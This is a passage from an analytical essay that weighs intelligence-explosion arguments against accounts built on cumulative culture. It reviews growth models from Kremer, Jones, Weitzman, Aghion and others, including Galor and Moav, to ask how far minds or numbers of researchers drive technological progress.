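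Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that step needs support. Even if each system designs a better one, the gains could shrink each time. The philosopher David Chalmers calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis: an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

Yudkowsky compares self-improving intelligence to a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. For intelligence, k is roughly how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If k is one half, a first gain of 10 points leads to gains of 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20. If k is 1.1, the gains are 10, 11 and 12.1 points, and they keep growing. Even a k slightly above 1 can produce fast growth, depending on how long each round takes. The first reactor,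 in 1942, ran at a k of 1.0006, and its neutron output doubled every two minutes. Formal models of self-improving research are attempts to estimate k for machines.

Yudkowsky's own reason for expecting a high value is human evolution. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19 percent. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain should then shrink and save the energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, until they were about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so extra thinking must have remained worth the energy it used. He also sees no sign that each improvement took evolution much longer than the last. He puts 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans.

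Yudkowsky acknowledges that the three fossils are arbitrary markers, and that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today, so the pressure for bigger brains seems to have eased. But the benefit of larger brains was also more surviving children, which is different from better technology and very different from the ability to design brains. Culture may also explain why larger brains were an advantage. *The origins of human cumulative culture* treats advanced human cognition as a consequence of selection for passing on accumulated know-how. If so, some of what Yudkowsky counts as a return on intelligence may be a return on that know-how.

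### A small difference with very large effects

In gross anatomy, the human brain is much like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain with a larger prefrontal cortex, yet humans have reached the moon. One possible explanation is that a small cognitive difference carried humans past the threshold at which knowledge can accumulate, and the accumulated knowledge may have then produced the large difference in achievement.

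Henrich's formula for skill in a copying population shows how this could work. In a population of 500 with b (the spread of learners' results) set to 1, average skill drops by 0.21 points per generation if the typical learner falls 7 points short of the person copied. If better memory or attention cuts the shortfall to 6, average skill rises by 0.79 points per generation instead. A one-point difference in copying can therefore determine whether a population gradually loses a skill or keeps improving it. The eventual gap between two such populations depends mostly on how long the process has run, so it is a poor guide to the size of the mental difference that started it.

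This fits both views, since nothing would have accumulated without the cognitive change, but the change was small and nearly all of the resulting power is inherited. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* attributes the human jump to culture, which let each generation build on the last one's progress. Before that, most of what an animal learned died with it. Developers do not train AI systems by erasing everything each learner knows and starting again, so on this account the human jump is poor evidence for a "sharp left turn", a hypothetical sudden jump in an AI system's abilities. A reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, disputes the evolutionary history on the grounds that many animals learn a good deal from their parents without ever building a civilisation, so the ability to pass on knowledge cannot be the whole explanation.

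The implications of this for minds above the human level depend on whether other thresholds lie ahead. If humans have crossed the only one that matters, a more capable machine might be better in ordinary ways without opening up a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky argues both sides. Humans might be only 1 percent of the way past the communication threshold, since nobody can copy a skill from one head to another or make a thousand Einsteins, as one might with software. On the other hand, going from no accumulation to a little might matter far more than all later improvements, though it would then be hard to explain why the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did.

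He thinks there is a weaker case for a threshold of generality beyond which a mind can grasp anything worth grasping. Many people have tried and failed to learn linear algebra, so minds can clearly be more capable than theirs. He concedes that every future technology people can now imagine seems within human powers of abstraction, but he doesn't consider this strong evidence. He finds it implausible that such a young species has already crossed every important threshold.

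That seems reasonable, but the comparison with chimpanzees cannot establish it, because crossing one threshold doesn't show how many there are. The most concrete candidates for further thresholds, copying skills directly and duplicating experts, improve how minds share knowledge. Someone who credits human success to accumulated technology could accept both without conceding much about individual reasoning.

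### Learned ways of thinking

Technology may have helped shape human minds, as well as being made by them. The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that culture has shaped how people think as well as what they think. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes (2019) calls the distinctively human cognitive mechanisms "gadgets" and holds that children build them through contact with other people, much as they learn to read. Reading is her clearest example. Writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for genes to have evolved specially for it, but literate people have brain mechanisms dedicated to reading.

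Heyes extends the argument to imitation, on which much of cumulative culture depends. A boy who copies men with their hands behind their backs cannot see his own hands, so it is puzzling how he matches their posture. Many psychologists concluded that the ability must be inborn, partly because researchers in the 1970s reported that newborns copied facial expressions. However, a large study in 2016 found no imitation by newborns of any of 11 gestures. Training also changes who and what people imitate. Adults do not usually imitate robots, but after briefly making the same movements as a robot, they imitated robots as much as they imitated people.

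Heyes's book *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) also lists causal understanding, the ability Pinker's hunters use, among the gadgets. If she is right, the two sides of the dispute are partly crediting the same thing. But her claim about causal understanding is the least tested part of her theory. Her detailed case studies cover imitation, language, understanding other minds and choosing whom to learn from, and she leaves causal understanding for future research.

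Heyes agrees that people need some underlying capacity in order to learn. In her account, genetic evolution made humans friendlier than their ancestors and more attentive to one another. It also gave them a stronger general ability to learn, along with better working memory and self-control. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes a similar approach, in which small changes to a chimpanzee-like mind are enough to start a growing reliance on social learning. General cognitive capacity therefore remains part of Heyes's theory, in the form of a general ability to learn. It explains more in her theory than in Pinker's, because he credits evolution with ready-made intuitions about physics, living things and other minds.

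In a commentary published with Heyes's paper, Paul Badcock, Axel Constant and Maxwell Ramstead doubt that anyone can separate nature from culture so neatly. The inborn abilities probably evolved because information learned from others had become so important to survival. If so, it may be impossible to say whether the abilities or the culture came first. We can still ask what would happen if one now improved without the other, as a more capable machine would allow.

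### Intelligence, power and groups

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel ran into a different difficulty when someone asked him to define intelligence. He called it the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The questioner replied that this definition would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel decided that he had defined intelligence as power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people do not have the most of it, and physicists do not run the world. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate and do what it asks.

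This is a good reason to distinguish the broad and narrow senses of "intelligence", but it doesn't show that narrow ability matters little for power. Politicians also need charisma, ambition and a tolerance for risk. When a contest rewards many traits, the person who has the most of any one of them will rarely win, even if each trait is a large advantage.

Patel suggests that ability may matter more for groups than for individuals. Drawing on the economist Garett Jones, he says that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with that person's income, whereas national averages are strongly correlated with national outcomes. The national correlation may partly reflect the effect of wealth on ability, since richer countries can feed and school their children better. But ability could also plausibly matter more for nations because ideas are non-rival, so inventors usually capture only a small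 part of what their inventions are worth. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain gained a great deal from having many people like him. Comparing the incomes of more and less able people could therefore badly understate ability's effect on growth.

Muthukrishna and Henrich would say that Britain's advantage lay in how many such people it had and how well they were connected. Yudkowsky doubts that numbers matter that much. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people. About 5,000 voted on a typical move, and several strong young players advised them. The team played far better than its members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky later noted that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions.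 Kasparov had also learned from generations of earlier players. Still, thousands of weaker players together did not match him, partly because they could exchange ideas only by talking and could not copy skill from their best member.

Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outthinking the world. The two scenarios may be hard to tell apart. Good pointed out in 1962 that human committees have to communicate through speech, which is slow. He thought that if machines were connected tightly enough, whether they counted as one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

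## Growth models driven by the stock of ideas and the number of people

Several standard growth models rely on little more than the fact that a group can outdo its members simply by being large. They hold ability per person fixed, so research input R in the idea production function becomes a count of people. The models differ in how quickly they assume ideas get harder to find, and therefore in whether long-run growth requires the number of people to keep rising.

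### Why population growth sped up

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, makes the Malthusian assumption that population grows until income per person falls back to a fixed level. He also assumes that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are, so twice as many people invent twice as much.

Let A be technology, L population and s the share of output that goes to land, with the amount of land fixed. Output is then

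Y = A L^(1−s)

The rest follows in four steps.

1. Income per person, Y/L, is A L^(−s). It falls as population rises.
2. Population settles where income per person equals the fixed level y, which gives L = (A/y)^(1/s). Population therefore grows 1/s times as fast as technology. With land's share at one third, a 1 percent better technology supports about 3 percent more people.
3. Everyone is a potential inventor, so technology grows at the rate δL. This is the idea production function with R = L, λ = 1 and β = 0.
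4. Putting the two together,

growth rate of population = (δ/s) × L

So a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. This growth is much faster than ordinary exponential growth, which has a constant percentage rate.

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. In his simplest regression, each additional billion people is associated with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth per year, and growth is near zero when the population is near zero. The last column of the table below applies that figure to some of his dates.

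| Year | Population (millions) | Growth that followed (% a year) | Growth at 0.52 points per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.002 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

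This crude model fits the past two thousand years surprisingly well, but earlier periods poorly. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes tens of millennia of very limited progress, which is roughly what the model predicts for a few million people. But growth after 5000 BC was more than ten times what the regression line predicts. This error barely affects the regression because it is tiny in absolute terms and the large recent numbers dominate the fit. Kremer himself found some sign of a break around 200 BC, and suggested that people settling new land, or biological evolution, might explain it.

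The relationship could not have lasted in any case. At 0.52 percentage points of annual growth per billion people, population takes about 950 years to grow from 100 million to 200 million, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so population would become infinite after about 1,900 years. In 1960 three electrical engineers, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, extrapolated a similar curve and announced, presumably as a joke, that this would happen on Friday 13 November 2026.

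Kremer explains why population growth levelled off. Populations take time to grow, so as technological progress speeds up, they fall behind it and income per person rises slowly. Above some level of income, people have fewer children, so population growth slows and income rises faster. In this account, the escape from Malthusian stagnation requires neither a change in human ability nor a special event around 1800.

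Kremer calculated how strongly ideas would have to build on one another for accumulated technology to explain the historical record without any effect from the number of people. He found that β would have to be about −3, so that each doubling of technology multiplied its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise anything like eightfold.

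### Five regions cut off by the sea

Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people, and Kremer's model predicts that their technology would advance faster. He compared the regions as they were in about 1500.

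| Region | Land (million km²) | Population | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking by technology matches the ranking by area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, all of which mainland Australians had. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to population, the five regions would fall into this order by chance once in 120 times.

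Those odds don't account for the ways the regions differed besides size. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could have helped its people regardless of their number. Flinders Island is weak evidence too, since a very small population can die out from bad luck alone.

The model predicts the regions' order better than their population densities. When Kremer set its one free parameter to match the Old World, the model predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of his estimate of the actual figure. The parameter was also about six times higher than the value he got from world population. The model correctly implies that Australia and Tasmania would both stay close to where they began, because growth is very slow in such small populations. It cannot account for Tasmania's loss of tools, which Henrich's model was built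 to explain. Kremer mentions the loss in a footnote and thinks such cases matter little for the world as a whole.

A more familiar objection is that China and India had enormous populations, yet neither led the Industrial Revolution. Kremer's main answer is that ideas spread. Belgium is rich even though Belgians did not invent most of what they use, so the population that counts is everyone whose inventions can eventually reach a place. He also allows that poorer people may invent less. But a larger population would slow invention by making people poorer only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income.

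Technology is the immediate source of output in this model, and the number of people is the underlying driver. The model treats mental ability as a constant. Kremer writes that a larger population has more people "lucky or smart enough" to invent things, but the model does not distinguish luck from ability. Constant ability is a large assumption over a million years, because his series begins with *Homo erectus*, whose brain was considerably smaller than ours. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, discusses a version in which the ability to innovate also evolves.

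### Why growth did not keep speeding up

If β is zero, more researchers should always mean faster growth, as in Paul Romer's 1990 model. Economists call this a scale effect. Jones (1995) pointed out in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the modern record contradicts it. The share of US workers doing research roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993 (Jones 2002), and the workforce itself grew, but income per person kept growing at about the same rate as it had for over a century.

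Jones's solution was to let β be greater than zero. For the growth rate of technology, δ R^λ A^(−β), to stay constant, R^λ then has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. Write n for the growth rate of research input and g for the growth rate of technology. R^λ grows at λn and A^β grows at βg, so

g = λn/β

With λ at 1 and β at 3, research input growing by 3 percent a year sustains technological growth of 1 percent.

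Neither the constant δ nor the number of researchers appears in the formula. A country that doubles its research effort once, and keeps it there, ends up with technology about 26 percent better than it would have been (a factor of 2 to the power λ/β, or the cube root of 2). Economists call this a level effect, because growth is faster only during the transition and then returns to its old rate.

Growth can take a long time to return to its sustainable rate. Jones calculates how long an economy whose technology is growing at 2 percent would take to get halfway back to a sustainable rate of 1 percent. It takes 14 years if β is 3 and 203 years if β is 0.2. A temporary boost with a half-life of two centuries would be very hard to tell from a permanent one, which is partly why economists still disagree about whether such boosts last.

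Growth can be uneven even when research input grows steadily. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles (2026)* finds that if knowledge also goes out of date, the rising difficulty of research can make an economy alternate between periods of high and low innovation.

### How much harder ideas have become

The direct evidence for a positive β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with results for particular products, for firms and for the whole US economy. Its best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. By the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The pace of doubling had hardly changed, so the average researcher was contributing about one eighteenth as much to it.

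Surprisingly, the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen quite slowly for chips. Setting λ to 1 in Jones's formula and rearranging gives β = n/g, where n is the growth rate of research effort and g is the growth rate of the technology. Research effort on chips grew by roughly 6 percent a year and chip density by 35 percent, so β is only about 0.2. For corn and soybeans, β is around 6 or 7, so research has to grow six or seven times as fast as productivity. For the US economy as a whole, it is about 3.

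Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage improvement should be the benchmark. The objection is reasonable for chips, because with β at 0.2 a fixed team of researchers would add more transistors each year than the year before, even as the percentage gain fell. It is weaker for the whole economy, where even the absolute gains from a given amount of research shrink. The finding doesn't predict stagnation as long as research effort keeps growing. A forum post, *Draft for comment*, says that readers from outside economics have misread the paper as predicting it.

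A less obvious difficulty is that the modern estimate does not fit Kremer's history very well. If β is not zero in his model, population growth is proportional to L raised to the power λ − βs, and that power is roughly 1 in his data. With λ at 1, β at 3 and land's share at one third, the power is 0, and population growth should not have sped up at all. Counting capital as a separate input lowers land's share to perhaps one tenth and raises the power to 0.7, which is closer. When Kremer tried to fit both periods himself, he got a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6. He measured research input by population growth, whereas Bloom and colleagues count research effort, which has grown much faster, so they need a higher β to explain the same growth. Ideas may also have been easier to build on when there were fewer of them. Either way, a β of 3 is unreliable for prehistory, and the prehistoric acceleration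 is weak evidence about growth over the next century.

### Where American growth came from

In Jones's model the growth of population is the only thing that can sustain growth for ever. One might expect it to account for most of the growth that has actually happened. Jones (in the same paper as the half-lives) finds that it accounts for very little. He divides up the 2 percent annual growth in US income per person since 1950 like this:

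| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling per worker | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of people and resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

The third line covers changes such as the decline of discrimination, which let more women and Black Americans take up work that suited their talents. The last two lines split the 1 percent a year that Jones attributes to new ideas. He calculates the contribution of labour force growth by assuming that λ/β is one third and that the labour force grew by 1 percent a year, then attributes the rest to the rising share of researchers. A different λ/β would change the split. Jones calls the whole exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

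Every source of growth in the table except population growth has a limit. People cannot spend their whole lives in school, and the share of people with jobs cannot exceed 100 percent. If these changes all ended and population kept growing by 1 percent a year, income growth would drop to about 0.3 percent. The share of workers doing research can probably keep rising the longest, since it is still small, and Jones adds that China and India may have many talented people who have never had the chance to do research. But world population may shrink. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* summarises a result that, in that case, living standards stop rising while the population gradually vanishes.

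In this model, as in Kremer's, lasting growth comes directly from ideas, but it ultimately depends on growth in the number of researchers rather than the number itself. Schooling makes people more capable and contributed more to growth than population growth did, but the model treats that contribution as a one-time gain.

### More combinations than anyone can test

The models so far describe how many ideas researchers produce but not where the ideas come from. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) proposed that new ideas are combinations of old ones, and compared research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to breed better ones.

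The number of possible combinations of ideas grows very quickly. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example that starts with 100 ideas. Researchers try every pair, and 1 percent of the pairs are useful. Those join the stock of ideas, and researchers pair them with everything else in the next round.

| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | New useful ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
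| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 61 |
| 3 | 210 | 10,919 | 109 |
| 4 | 319 | 28,776 | 288 |
| 5 | 607 | 133,200 | 1,332 |
| 6 | 1,939 | 1,694,970 | 16,950 |

For the first few rounds this could pass for exponential growth. By round six the new ideas far outnumber all the earlier ones.

But researchers have to test the pairs. If they can manage only 10,000 tests a round, the first two rounds in the table stay the same, and every later round yields 100 useful ideas. Those 100 ideas increase the stock by nearly half in round three but by only 8 percent ten rounds later, while the number of untested combinations keeps growing. The idea production function behaves the same way when β is 1 and research input is constant. Weitzman's main point is that growth is ultimately limited more by the capacity to process ideas into usable form than by the supply of possible ideas.

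*Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) extended the model by making the amount of research an economic decision, since testing uses up resources and a society can devote more or less of its income to it.

Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, brought combinations back in a different way, by asking how good the best idea so far is likely to be. For many distributions of quality, the best of N random draws improves only with the logarithm of N, as in Henrich's calculation for the most skilled person in a community. Each doubling of N adds the same small amount, so steady growth needs an enormous increase in the number of draws. Combinations can provide that increase. If a cook can use or leave out each of n ingredients, there are 2^n recipes, so every added ingredient doubles the number of recipes and raises the expected quality of the best one by the same amount.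 If the number of ingredients grows by 2 percent a year, so does the quality of the best recipe. Taken literally, this requires trying every recipe, and 30 ingredients already make about a billion, so Weitzman's limit applies again.

In Weitzman's model, progress comes directly from combining existing ideas, and the capacity to test those combinations drives it. That capacity could be laboratory space, trial fields or money, rather than minds or a number of people as such. A better mind would help if it could tell which pairs to skip. Someone who could discard nine tenths of the useless pairs without testing them would help about as much as a laboratory nearly ten times the size. Weitzman leaves open how far thinking can replace testing, and the answer probably differs a great deal between mathematics and medicine.

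### Growth without more researchers

Many growth economists do not accept that progress needs an ever-growing number of researchers. Around 1998, several of them offered another explanation for why more research had not meant faster growth. In their models, known as second-wave endogenous growth models, a larger population develops more products and spreads its researchers across them. If the population and the number of products both double, each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate. Consumers benefit from the extra variety, but growth does not accelerate, and it continues even when the population stops growing.

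Some evidence supports this. *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the number of US firms has grown in proportion to population, while the number of research workers per firm has stayed roughly stable. But Bloom and colleagues found that a constant research effort yields less and less even on a single product.

Aghion and colleagues reply that products get replaced. Engineers improved film cameras until there was little left to improve, and then the digital camera brought new problems to solve in sensors and software. In their model, firms run out of improvements and eventually close, while new firms enter with products that can still be improved. Each new product starts at a fixed fraction of the average quality at the time. When they calibrate the model to US data, a fall in population growth from 1 percent to zero reduces growth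 in consumption per person only from 2 percent to 1.78 percent.

The authors chose the parameters to produce 2 percent growth, so the calibration illustrates the model but doesn't test it. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption about the quality at which new products start. If they started at some fixed level instead, the gains made on each old product would be lost when it disappeared, and the authors acknowledge that growth would again depend on population. They cite some support for their assumption, such as evidence that newer American factories start out more productive than earlier ones did. In effect, they assume that accumulated technology passes to new products at no extra cost, however much of it there is.

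Growth in these models comes directly, for the most part, from improvements within each product, and the research effort devoted to each product drives those improvements. A constant number of people with constant ability can sustain growth indefinitely. Policies that reward research can permanently raise the growth rate, whereas in Jones's model they cannot.

### Too many products

In models where growth depends on the number of researchers per product, an economy could, strangely, grow much faster by having fewer products. Trammell (2025), in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, argues that in almost all of these models an economy that shrank its range of products quickly enough could produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time.

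In a modest version, 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, ten on each, and every product improves by 2 percent a year. The researchers then all move to ten of the products. Each now has 100 researchers and, if returns to research do not diminish, improves by 20 percent a year. Consumers lose nine tenths of their variety, which cuts the value of consumption by a little more than half under the taste for variety that Aghion and colleagues assume. With 20 percent growth, that value catches up with its old path in under five years.

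*The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects (2026)* puts the welfare gain from permanently returning to an early modern range of products at about the same as making everyone 100 times richer. Any large country, and perhaps even a firm or a charity, could have tried something like this, so it seems unlikely that nobody would have stumbled on such a large gain.

Trammell sees two ways to keep the models, and they have quite different consequences for machines that do research.

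Perhaps returns to research on any one product diminish severely. No team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. If there is a maximum speed at which people or machines can improve a given product, crowding researchers onto a few products gains nothing, and the paradox disappears. Aghion and colleagues include such a maximum in their model and credit Trammell and Jones with pointing out the need for it. Full automation would then still speed up growth, because robots could build more robots and get steadily better at it, but more gradually than in the usual semi-endogenous forecasts, where output approaches infinity at a finite date. If the stock of robots at first grew by 20 percent a year, and they became at most 5 percent better at building robots each year, growth would take about 14 years to reach 40 percent.

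The alternative is that the paradox is real, and that economies have wasted most of their research for centuries. On this view, each entrepreneur needs a patent or a trade secret to make a profit, so people keep reinventing what already exists and gain little except more variety. Automated researchers who coordinated well enough to avoid this could then bring about extremely fast growth, even if they were no more numerous or intelligent than the human researchers of several generations ago and could not build anything. The gain would come entirely from organisation, which would be a surprising result for the dispute over minds and technology.

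Trammell finds this much less plausible than a speed limit on each product. But the 2026 paper also calls severely diminishing returns empirically questionable, and concludes that the spread of research over more products is probably not the main reason growth hasn't accelerated. Trammell's best guess is that most of the decline in progress per researcher comes from ideas getting harder to find, as Jones proposed. He still gives the second-wave models some weight because so many growth theorists believe them, and he worries that forecasts of AI's effects have relied almost entirely on Jones's approach.

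## Growth models driven by ability, and the evidence from countries and inventors

In the growth models described so far, all researchers have roughly the same ability. Economists first used differences in ability to explain how quickly people adopt existing technology, and later to explain how quickly they invent.

### Skill and the speed of adoption

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, thought education mattered more in work that keeps changing, where someone has to find out about new techniques and judge which are worth trying, than in a fixed job such as running a power saw. They objected that growth theory treated education as a way to get better at a fixed job.

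Their evidence came from American farms. Farmers with more schooling adopted profitable innovations earlier, apparently because they could make better use of farm journals and advice from the Department of Agriculture. A farmer who got less out of the journals was sensible to wait until a better-educated friend had succeeded with the new technique. Some of this pattern may be spurious, since prosperous and progressive families could afford more schooling. Still, it adds to the anthropologists' account of copying, because the friend being copied first had to work out from written evidence that the technique was worth the risk.

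In their main model, T is the best technology available, A is the technology actually in use, and h is the average education of the people who decide what to adopt. Then

dA/dt = c(h) × (T − A)

where c, the speed of adoption, rises with education. T grows at a constant rate, which the model takes as given. A country far behind the frontier grows fast because it has a lot to adopt. As it catches up its growth slows, until A grows exactly as fast as T and stays a fixed proportion behind. The table shows how much of the frontier technology a country ends up using.

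| Speed of adoption, c | Frontier grows 2% a year | Frontier grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 33% |
| 4% | 67% | 50% |
| 8% | 80% | 67% |

Suppose the frontier grows at 2 percent and a country raises c from 2 to 4 percent. Its growth initially jumps from 2 to 4 percent, then gradually returns to 2 percent, with half of the adjustment taking about 12 years. Technology ends up a third higher than it would have been. More education therefore raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. The effect is larger when the frontier grows faster. If the frontier grew at 4 percent, the same change in c would raise technology by half. If the frontier stopped growing, every country with any education would eventually catch up fully, and extra schooling would bring no lasting gain.

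In this model, ability ultimately drives how much accumulated technology a country uses. The model does not explain where that technology comes from.

### Skill and the rate of invention

Benhabib and Spiegel (1994), in *The role of human capital in economic development*, let education speed up invention as well:

growth rate of A = i(h) + c(h) × (T − A)/A

T is now the technology of the leading country, and i(h) is the rate at which a country's own inventions improve its technology. Suppose this rate is 2 percent a year in the leading country. A less educated country with a rate of 1 percent and an adoption speed of 2 percent ends up growing at 2 percent, with two thirds of the leader's technology. A country with more education than the leader eventually overtakes it, though this can take an extremely long time.

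They tested these ideas on 78 countries between 1965 and 1985. Growth in physical capital strongly predicted income growth, but growth in schooling had no clear effect, and the estimate was usually slightly negative. This was contrary to the conventional approach, which treats education as one more input, like machinery, and so implies that income should grow faster where schooling does. Several African countries had begun with so little schooling that a modest improvement counted as a huge proportional increase, which could have skewed the results, but they were much the same without Africa.

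The level of schooling predicted growth better. The estimate implies that, among countries with the same starting income and the same growth in capital and labour, one with twice the average schooling grew about 0.4 percentage points a year faster. Benhabib and Spiegel then split the countries into thirds by income. In the poorest third, schooling seemed to raise growth by helping countries catch up. In the richest third, it seemed to do so by helping them invent, and an extra year of schooling was associated with about 0.2 percentage points more annual growth. Neither effect appeared in the middle third. These results roughly fit the idea that poor countries borrow technology and rich ones have to invent it. But each third contains only 26 countries, and the result for invention narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

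Countries with more schooling also invested more relative to the capital they already had. Rossi, in *Human Capital and Macroeconomic Development*, describes this as one of three ways skill might raise output: people can use it directly in production, it can make complementary investment worthwhile, and it can help them adopt new technology. Growth accounting would credit the resulting investment to capital, even if skill caused it.

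The invention term implies that, if i depends only on the level of education, a one-time improvement in schooling permanently raises the leader's growth rate, as in the idea production function with β at zero. But average schooling in the United States rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, and growth did not speed up. Jones makes this objection to a related model by Robert Lucas, and it applies here too.

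### A tenfold rise in researcher ability

With β above zero, more able researchers boost growth a lot, but only temporarily. A researcher who is ten times as productive as an ordinary one counts as ten in research input R. Suppose every researcher becomes ten times as able overnight and then improves no further. With β at 3 and λ at 1, the growth rate of technology is δ R A^(−3), so it immediately rises tenfold. But each advance makes the next one harder to find, so growth slows and returns to its old rate once A^3 is ten times as high as it would otherwise have been. At that point A is higher by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.15.

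The table shows this path for an economy whose technology had been growing at 1 percent a year and whose number of researchers grows at 3 percent a year throughout.

| Years after the change | Technology relative to its old path | Annual growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.49 | 3.0% |
| 25 | 1.79 | 1.7% |
| 50 | 2.00 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 2.12 | 1.0% |
| Eventually | 2.15 | 1% |

More than two thirds of the gain arrives within 25 years. Doubling technology is a large gain, equal to about 70 years of growth at 1 percent a year, but it is perhaps less than one would expect from making every scientist in the world ten times as able. The result is very sensitive to β. With the value of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips, technology would eventually be 100,000 times better. With a β of 6, near their values for corn and soybeans, it would be only 1.47 times better.

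Ability would have to keep growing to raise the growth rate permanently. With a fixed number of researchers, it would have to grow by 3 percent a year to sustain 1 percent growth in technology. Jones doubts that schooling can do this. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, someone with 20 years of education is about 2.7 times as productive as someone with none, but the next generation will be no more productive if it studies for the same time. For education to make each generation proportionally more able than the last, children whose parents know twice as much would have to learn twice as much in every hour at school. Jones finds essentially no evidence for that.

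The calculation also assumes that ten ordinary researchers can replace one who is ten times as able, but Kasparov's win over thousands of weaker players suggests that they may not be able to. If some discoveries are beyond any number of ordinary researchers, a rise in ability would do more than the equation implies. Exceptional people might also invent methods that make later research easier, which would lower β.

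### Selection before the take-off

Ability, or the willingness to invest in it, might also change from one generation to the next because some families have more surviving children than others. Galor and Moav (2002), in *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth*, built a model in which such a change brings about the Industrial Revolution. The trait that changes in their main model is a preference rather than intelligence. Some parents care more about the quality of their children, meaning their health and education, and others care relatively more about having many. Children inherit this preference, and Galor and Moav say the theory works whether they inherit it through genes or upbringing.

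Parents who want fewer, better-educated children can end up with more descendants, though the reason is not obvious. Suppose raising a child takes a tenth of a parent's working time, educating the child takes another twentieth, and educated adults earn a fifth more than uneducated ones. Each child in the model has one parent, so one child per adult keeps the population steady.

- An uneducated parent near subsistence spends 90 percent of her time earning enough to live on. The remaining 10 percent is enough for one uneducated child.
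- An educated parent earns the same amount in 75 percent of her time. The remaining 25 percent is enough for 1.67 educated children.

The families who value education therefore grow as a share of the population, even though each of their children costs more. In the model, technology improves faster as average education rises, so technological progress slowly speeds up. Faster technological change makes education more valuable, because educated people adapt to new techniques more easily. Eventually, even parents who never cared much about education start paying for it. That raises average education further, technological progress speeds up again, and the economy escapes Malthusian stagnation.

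After the take-off, the advantage reverses. If both kinds of parent are rich enough to spend 30 percent of their time on children, and raising and educating a child take as much time as before, parents who don't educate their children can have three, while those who do can have only two. Eventually the families who especially value education disappear from the model, but growth continues because fast technological change gives everyone else a reason to send their children to school. On this account, earlier bursts of invention faded because too few parents responded by educating their children.

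Galor and Moav show that the same mechanism could work if innate ability were the inherited trait. Able people would earn more, educate their children more and leave more descendants. But they warn that intelligence may have largely stopped changing tens of thousands of years before the take-off, in which case it was a precondition and not the trigger. They suggest that selection for a preference for investing in children could have come later, because earlier societies shared food and childcare across the whole group, so parents gained little by investing more in their own children.

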